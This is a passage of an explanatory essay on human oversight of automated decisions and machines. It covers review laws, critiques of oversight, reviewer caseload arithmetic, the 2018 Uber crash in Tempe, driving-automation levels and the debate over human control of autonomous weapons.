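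The enforcement rules are stronger in one respect. Once someone bringing a case shows that the employer used such software, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the law. That should discourage employers from denying that the software mattered. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, a small sum for a large company, though enforcers can also seek punitive damages and legal costs.

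Under Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, a health insurer can't refuse a claim or a request for approval as not medically necessary until a medical director has individually reviewed the refusal. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on somebody else's recommendation. This summary comes from Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article from a healthcare software vendor. The insurer can still approve treatment automatically, so the law saves doctors' time for decisions that go against the patient.

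In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. The word "individually" in Arizona's rule appears to forbid approving refusals in batches, but a doctor who opened each file for ten seconds could claim to have reviewed it individually.

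### Green's objection

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green thinks many such laws do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed that officials could depart from the machine's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them relied on people being able to oversee algorithms well, and Green argued that the research shows they mostly can't. People follow bad advice, reject good advice, and often do both more for some groups than for others.

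His second argument is that promising human oversight makes a doubtful system easier to adopt. An agency that proposed to let COMPAS sentence people by itself would meet fierce opposition. With a judge in charge, the same program seems to be only a modest source of information, and people expect the judge to handle its faults. The Loomis decision is a good example, since the court gave five reasons for doubting COMPAS and relied on trial judges to bear them in mind. Oversight also makes it easy to blame the judge or caseworker when something goes wrong, even though someone else bought the software.

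Green would still let people oversee algorithms, but he wants an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review that evidence and could refuse the proposal. In Australia, such a review might have shown Parliament the lawyers' warning about averaging before the first letter went out.

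His argument is strongest where oversight is the main reason for accepting a system. It is less decisive where the alternative is an unaided official, who also makes mistakes and rarely has to prove their competence in advance. A system with imperfect oversight could still be better than what it replaces, and an agency may need a trial to find out. In *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026), Isabella Banks accepts that oversight is unreliable but looks for a different remedy, arguing that an overseer's expertise depends on relationships with colleagues, with the system's developers and with the people affected. A caseworker who sits alone with a program whose answers look certain may stop asking a colleague who knows that a local employer always sends its wage records late.

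### Nine jobs for one person

Before asking whether people can do the job, somebody has to decide what it is. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguished nine roles that a person might have:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch and fix mistakes |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails |
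| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility or legal liability |
| Stand-in | Show that something has been done, or represent human values |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

"Humans in the Loop" warns lawmakers against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Fitts's list is the famous example. The trap is to assume that combining a person with a machine gives the strengths of both. The combination may instead have the machine's rigidity and the person's inattention, plus new mistakes in the handover between them.

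The roles can also conflict. Someone employed to catch errors should work through the most doubtful files, perhaps without meeting anyone, while someone employed to protect dignity should meet the people who are about to lose something, even when their cases are clear. A manager who judges both by how many files they close will get neither good error-checking nor protection of dignity. Most of the laws above don't specify which of these roles the person should fill, although Arizona's requirement of independent medical judgement comes close.

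### If the person is no more accurate

Some of these roles, such as protecting the right to be heard, would still be worth having even if the machine made fewer mistakes without a human. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron described how programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. People lost benefits under rules that no legislature had passed, and it was hard for them to find out why. Citron wanted them to have proper notice of the reasons and a hearing, with the official in charge explaining in detail how much they had relied on the computer. This would sometimes correct an error, and it would also let people answer the case against them, even if they lost.

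In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), Frank Pasquale warned against turning too much legal work into code. Legal reasons come in ordinary language, which the person affected can understand and dispute, and a lawyer or official has to answer for them. If a judge tells Loomis "you have broken the terms of your supervision before", Loomis can admit, deny or explain it, whereas a score of 8 out of 10 gives him little to argue with.

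Mercy is a separate matter because it means departing from a rule that applies correctly. Suppose a father loses a month's benefit because he handed in a form a day late while his daughter was in intensive care. The program has made no error, but an official with the power to waive the deadline can decide not to enforce it in his case. A programmer could add an exception for sick children, but it would not cover a father who was late because he was at his brother's funeral.

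Responsibility is harder to transfer to software. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. Unlike a program, a judge could become a defendant and knows it. Their argument resembles Weizenbaum's objection to automated judges, but doesn't depend on what machines can understand.

Requiring a human decision also has drawbacks. The discretion that allows mercy also let Virginia's judges show more leniency to white defendants with high scores. People also give reasons other than their real ones, as the trial judge in Loomis's case might have done without realising. And people can feel heard without affecting the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students could comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, and others only once it was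 final. Even the second group thought the procedure fairer than students who had no say. This result gives some support for hearings, but it also suggests that an agency could use them to make people feel better about decisions it never intended to reconsider, which is what worries Green.

A person who signs a decision without reading it gives no reasons, shows no mercy and listens to nobody. The arguments for requiring a human decision therefore support only rules that give the person enough time to decide.

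### Five hundred cases in a day

Suppose a reviewer at a benefits office has to check 500 automated decisions in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, she has about 58 seconds for each. If ten of the decisions are wrong and she catches 30% of the errors at this speed, she corrects three.

The office could instead send her only the 50 cases where the program is least certain. These contain six of the ten errors. She would have nearly ten minutes for each case and catch 80% of those six errors.

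| | All 500 cases | 50 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 58 seconds | 9.6 minutes |
| Errors among the cases she sees | 10 | 6 |
| Errors she corrects | 3 | 4.8 |
| Errors left | 7 | 5.2 |

The 30% and 80% are invented, but there is reason to expect her to do better with the smaller pile even without the extra time, because errors make up 12% of it and only 2% of the full pile. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching pictures for an object missed 30% of the objects when one picture in a hundred contained one, but only 7% when half did.

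She may also change correct decisions to wrong ones. If she does this to 1% of the correct cases she sees, checking all 500 adds 4.9 errors and removes three, so the office would do better without her. Checking only the 50 adds just 0.44 errors, which strengthens the case for giving her the smaller pile. The rule about overrides from the hundred scans applies here too.

The result is worse for the people in the other 450 cases. Four of them have received a wrong decision. When she checked everything, each of the four had about a 30% chance of a correction, and now they have none. The program was confident in these wrong decisions, and such mistakes may affect some groups more than others. A program trained mostly on data from people with steady wages could assign high confidence to wrong decisions about fruit pickers. Robodebt's formula divided annual income by 26 and made no allowance for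 uncertainty.

The law may not allow the office to review only 50 of the 500 decisions. If they were refusals of medical treatment in Arizona, a medical director would have to review every one. Under Article 22, the other 450 would be fully automated decisions, so the office would need one of the exceptions and would have to let people ask for human intervention. Reviewing all 500 for ten minutes each would take ten reviewers. If they also caught 80% of the errors, they would correct eight instead of 4.8, at ten times the cost in wages. Whether correcting another 3.2 errors justifies nine more salaries depends on how a mistake affects the person concerned. Late bus passes and refused cancer treatments therefore call for different levels of review, which a legislature can set but a program for sorting files can't.

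As a less time-consuming, partial remedy, the reviewer could spend an hour a day checking six cases picked at random from the 450. This will rarely help the four people, but it should reveal a serious fault. If a change to the program made one in ten of its confident decisions wrong, and she recognised 80% of the errors she saw, she would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one within 30 cases, or five working days.

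### Designing the reviewer's job

Lawmakers should first write down what the reviewer is for, as Crootof and her colleagues recommend. The case for this rests mostly on argument, but the benefits office shows why it matters. If the reviewer's job is to correct errors, she should review the 50 doubtful cases and a random sample. If her job is to hear people out, she should see everyone who is about to lose their income, and the office should measure something other than corrections.

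She also needs information the program did not have, such as payslips in Robodebt or the extra facts that the better bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have used. Recording her own view before seeing the program's is a less certain safeguard, since it did not help the doctors with the failing heart-sound aid. California's law would be stronger if it required at least one source the software had not used, so that the warehouse manager had to ask a supervisor or count some parcels.

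To give reviewers enough time, a law or an agency could set a maximum caseload. Nobody can force a reviewer to think, but software can record how long each file was open, and an average of 1.2 seconds would be hard to defend. The limit should depend on the decision, since requiring at least ten minutes for every bus pass would mostly cause delays.

A reviewer's authority over a program depends on what happens when she disagrees with it. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written report, she will learn to agree. The office could instead ask for written reasons in a random sample of both agreements and disagreements. If Kentucky's judges followed official advice partly to avoid blame, a rule protecting reviewers who record a reason for departing from the program might do more than telling them they are free to disagree. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule directly.

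The evidence for planted errors is better. Airports insert pictures of imaginary guns and bombs into X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener whether they caught them. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find more of the rare targets afterwards. A benefits office could add a few invented claimants to the pile each week, but it would have to remove them before anybody sent a payment or a demand. The volunteers in Wolfe's experiments were also searching pictures, which is simpler than reading a file.

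Publishing override rates would help courts apply the SCHUFA test and would reveal any reviewer who has approved 10,000 decisions without changing one. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with risk scores in about 10% of cases, so a much lower rate would deserve an explanation. But a rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were right, and a target of 10% would encourage reviewers to change decisions at random. An agency should publish the rates alongside the results of its random checks, and separately for different groups of people, since reviewers can be more lenient with some groups than others. We don't know whether publishing the rates improves decisions.

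Finally, people need to be able to appeal to someone other than the original reviewer. A reviewer who missed an error the first time may not want to find it the second time, and may have only the same file. Knight adds that many insurers cannot reconstruct the data and rules behind an old decision, so whoever hears the appeal may be using different data and rules from those the program used. Her argument is sensible, although her employer has an interest in it. Keeping dated copies of the data and rules would solve the problem.

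Appeals can correct many decisions for the people who make them. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that private Medicare plans, which cover mostly older people, refused about 3.4 million requests for treatment in 2022. Patients or their doctors appealed against only about 10% of the refusals, and the plans wholly or partly reversed 83% of those, so appeals changed about 8% of all refusals. The patients who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases, or they may have been too ill, busy or discouraged to argue. A regulator could find out by sending a random sample of a few hundred unchallenged refusals to the people who hear appeals.

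## Robots, cars and weapons under human control, 2012–2026

A benefits office can give its reviewers more time by hiring more of them, but someone supervising a moving car has only seconds to prevent a crash. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the computer failed.

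### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives this sequence from the car's own records:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | The computer's classification of Herzberg | Its prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
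| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
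| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Whenever the classification changed, the program stopped using its record of where the object had been. This could leave it with only one position, which isn't enough to show that an object is moving. The program also didn't allow for people who meant to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

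The braking rules made things worse. If avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that came on very suddenly, the computer waited one second before responding and did not alert the operator during that time. Uber's engineers added the delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the computer would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. Braking at 7 metres per second squared for one second takes about 16 mph off a car's speed, though Uber's limit on how suddenly the brakes came on would have reduced this.

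The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own computer was driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the situation with a dummy, the car either missed it or slowed down a lot.

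### What the operator was doing

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. Records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

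The backup driver's lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another, on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She was not watching the road in either account.

Yet nineteen minutes earlier on the same trip, she had taken control three seconds after an alarm warned her that the computer was switching itself off. To stop before reaching Herzberg, she would have had to brake about two seconds before impact. An alarm five seconds before impact might therefore have been early enough, but the one she got came with 0.2 seconds left. Five seconds before impact, the computer had detected only an unknown object outside the car's path. If it had sounded an alarm for every such object, operators would soon have learned to ignore the alarms.

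Uber had also stopped using a second employee, who might have helped. Until autumn 2017 this employee sat in the test car with the driver and made notes on a laptop. Uber then gave the note-taking to the driver, with a simpler tablet, and could run more cars as a result. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people (Fortune, 2019). If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. Real pairs may do worse, since Skitka's student pairs missed as much as students working alone, although a driver would find it harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat.

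A camera in the car recorded Vasquez's face, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at the recordings before the crash. Supervisors rarely checked such videos, but in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones and dismissed nine of them. Uber therefore had good evidence that its operators did not always watch the road.

### The moral crumple zone

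The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the computer. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and operator supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

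A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that an operator can similarly absorb the blame when a machine fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. The operator is the person nearest to the accident, but may have had little control over it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, when he should have pushed it down. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning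 came back.

American headlines focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish points out that, for certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over. By that standard the machine had not malfunctioned, so the crew was the only part of the system left to blame.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly. The technicians could not see that anything had gone wrong, and by the time newspapers reported the accidents, months of inquiries had pointed to the software. Elish suggests crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident. Within days of the Tempe crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator.

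Vasquez does not fit the idea perfectly. She had a clear view, working brakes and three weeks' training, so she was partly to blame. But she could not turn on the Volvo's emergency braking, make the program keep a record of where Herzberg had been, or bring back the second operator. People at Uber made those decisions, and none of them faced a criminal charge.

### Cars that need a driver and cars that can stop

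Engineers usually describe driving automation with six levels published by SAE International, a standards body:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | May give warnings or brake briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches constantly and can take over at once |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the car requests it |
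| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can reach a safe state alone | Need not take over |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Need not take over |

Uber wanted a car that could handle its mapped routes without a driver, but its test version needed as much watching as a Level 2 car. Bainbridge had described this kind of sustained monitoring as nearly impossible, and the NTSB adds that people get worse at it as failures become rarer. If a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, its driver will see several in a month of commuting and stay wary. If engineers improve it to one every 50,000 miles, the driver may go years without seeing one.

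Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with manslaughter.

At Level 3 the driver may stop watching until the car requests help, so the request has to come early. UN rules for one type of Level 3 system give the driver ten seconds to respond before the car begins an emergency stop. At 65 mph a car covers about 950 feet in that time. The car can give that much warning before the end of a motorway, which is on the map, but not before a mattress falls off the lorry in front, so it still has to deal with sudden dangers by itself.

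A Level 4 robotaxi does not need its passenger to take over. If it has a fault or meets a situation it can't handle, it should put itself in what regulators call a *minimal risk condition*, which usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe. Staff in a distant office can then help. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says that its staff mostly answer questions, such as whether a lane is closed, while the car's software keeps driving. With this arrangement, staff don't have to brake the car over a radio link that might fail, and a stationary car can wait thirty seconds for their answer.

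Stopping is not always safe or simple. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Remote advice can also be delayed when many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said that its staff fell behind because so many of its cars requested confirmation at the dark junctions, and that the waiting cars added to the congestion. A company that hires enough staff only for the average number of requests will have too few during such a surge, when they are most needed.

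### Tracking and tracing

In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 used the phrase "meaningful human control" in a report on autonomy in British weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control, in cars as well as weapons. *Tracking* means that the whole system, including its human parts, responds to human reasons. *Tracing* means that its actions lead back to at least one person who understands it and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

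As Liu and Xu explain, both conditions come from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In this theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. A sleepwalker who steps on a cat does not control that action, because he would have stepped there however good his reasons for stopping.

In Tempe the most important reason was that a woman was in the road. That reason applied whether or not she was on a crosswalk, but the software gave little weight to the possibility that she might cross elsewhere. The car responded to another human reason, Uber's wish to avoid needless hard braking. Vasquez was supposed to make up for the software's limits, but she couldn't while she was looking down. The system therefore failed the tracking condition.

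Tracing is harder to judge. Vasquez knew she had a duty to watch for hours and had learned about the system's limits, but this knowledge did not make her good at watching for that long, and she had no say over the braking rules. The engineers understood those rules but were not in the car. The managers who removed the second operator had no safety department to advise them, and Uber's head of operations was also its safety manager. Responsibility can be traced to several of these people, each of whom had only part of the knowledge and power that control required, but the criminal case dealt with only one of them.

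These conditions do not require a person to approve every action. If Volvo's emergency braking system had been switched on, it would have responded to a person in the road without approval, and the engineers who understood it would have been answerable for its design. More automation would have meant more human control in this sense. The theory is less helpful when reasons conflict. A passenger wants a smooth ride, while a pedestrian wants the car to brake at the slightest doubt, and somebody still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each collision avoided.

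### "Appropriate" judgement over weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review most new weapons of this kind before development and again before use.

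The directive does not require a person to approve each target. Suppose a ship's captain switches on automatic guns for ten minutes because missiles are approaching, after checking that no airliner is nearby. The captain may have exercised enough judgement by choosing the time, place and kind of target. The word "appropriate" sensibly allows more automation in that situation than in a village full of civilians, but it also leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate.

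Campaigners want firmer limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). Someone who releases a drone to search a town for fighters does not know whom it will attack or whether they will be trying to surrender by then, whereas someone who fires a rifle has a good idea of where the bullet will go. Many campaigners also think it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide that a person should die, even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

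Military planners reply that some attacks arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, and that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. They also argue that a precise autonomous weapon could kill fewer civilians than artillery, that the laws of war already apply, and that a country that gives up such weapons may face an enemy that has kept them.

The argument from speed is strong for shooting down missiles, but the Red Cross would restrict such defences, not ban them. The argument is much weaker for a drone that searches for people over several hours. Jamming is a harder case. Suppose an operator picks out a tank, the drone locks on to it, and the enemy jams its link twenty seconds before impact. The operator chose the target, so the drone is still carrying out a human decision. But if an ambulance stops beside the tank in those twenty seconds, nobody can call off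 the attack. Instructing the drone to find another tank after it loses the link would leave much more of the decision to the machine.

According to Liu and Xu, the United States has criticised the phrase "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. The criticism is fair, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" is hardly more precise.

### Geneva, November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Before the review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed to start negotiating rules that would limit machines' ability to kill without human control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

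WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that, after talks that ran into the early morning of 21 November, the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. This is still a step beyond discussion, because a group of government experts will draft the agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

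A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Some observers and former military officials therefore think governments should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Governments did this with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. No single country could block that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours announced they would leave. A ban on autonomous weapons could have similar limits, with most signatures coming from countries that are not building them.

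### A robot arm in the operating theatre

*Human-machine Symbiosis* (Inga, Ruess and colleagues, 2021) describes *shared control*, in which a person and a robot act on the same task at the same time instead of taking turns, and each can feel through force what the other is doing. The paper mentions an older comparison with riding a horse, in which the rider can hold the reins tightly or let the animal find more of the way.

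Some surgeons use a robot arm called Mako to replace worn knees. The surgeon plans the cuts on a scan, then guides a saw attached to the arm. The blade moves freely inside the planned area, but the arm resists at the edge. The surgeon decides when to start, how quickly to cut and when to stop, while the arm helps prevent a slip into healthy tissue. Because the surgeon keeps a hand on the tool throughout, the robot never has to hand control suddenly to an inattentive person.

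The boundary is only as accurate as the robot's information about where the bone is. Surgeons attach markers to the leg so that a camera can track it. If a marker slips by three millimetres, the arm will allow a cut three millimetres out of place and resist the correct one. The surgeon therefore has to check the markers, keep watching the knee, and be able to stop the robot and finish with ordinary tools. Inga and colleagues also want the person to be able to switch the machine off completely, even when the two otherwise work as equals.

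### Designing for a person who may look away

Mako's boundary comes from a plan for one patient. Uber also set limits, allowing its computer to drive only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph and not in heavy rain or snow. But those limits did not match what the software could do. It could drive at night on roads where people often crossed away from crosswalks, although it had no proper way to predict that they would. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop with a limit of 25 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph needs

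(25 / 45)² ≈ 31%

of the distance it needs at 45.

Within those limits, the machine should be able to reach a safe state without a quick human response. Uber later left the Volvo's emergency brakes on and removed the one-second delay. The safe state depends on the machine and its surroundings. A saw can stop almost anywhere, but a car should not stop on a railway crossing. If a drone loses contact with its operator, calling off the attack is usually safest for civilians, but an enemy could then defeat the drone with a jammer. Armies that reject this rule accept more risk to civilians in exchange for a weapon that still works when jammed.

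Uber's computer alerted the operator before the car reached the end of its mapped area, and slowed the car if nobody took over. Engineers could have programmed a similar response for when an object's classification was uncertain. Herzberg's classification changed several times in about three seconds, which was good evidence that the software had not identified her. Easing off the accelerator at that point would have delayed the car by a few seconds if the object turned out to be harmless. It would also have caused fewer problems than an alarm, because Vasquez would not have had to respond.

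Operators could take over Uber's cars by braking, steering or pressing a large red knob, and these controls worked. But engineers should also test how long a stop takes from the moment a danger appears, including the time a person needs to look up and understand it. Vasquez's car needed about two seconds to stop after somebody hit the brakes. For a remotely controlled machine, the test should include a slow or broken connection.

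Operators also need to practise in realistic conditions. Uber's trainees drove on a closed course where motorised dummies moved into the road. This is useful, but a trainee who expects a dummy is already alert. A better exercise would put one in front of the car after an uneventful hour. The two junior pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, where they monitored more than they flew. Regular practice at flying by hand at high altitude, with false readings and contradictory alarms, would have been closer to what they faced.

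Finally, the machine should record what it detected, what it did and when the person stepped in. Without the car's logs, nobody could have shown that the computer detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash. The logs also contradicted Vasquez's statement to investigators that she had been using the tablet. But somebody has to read such records before an accident. On her first loop of the route that evening, Vasquez looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. After the crash, Uber fitted cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor.
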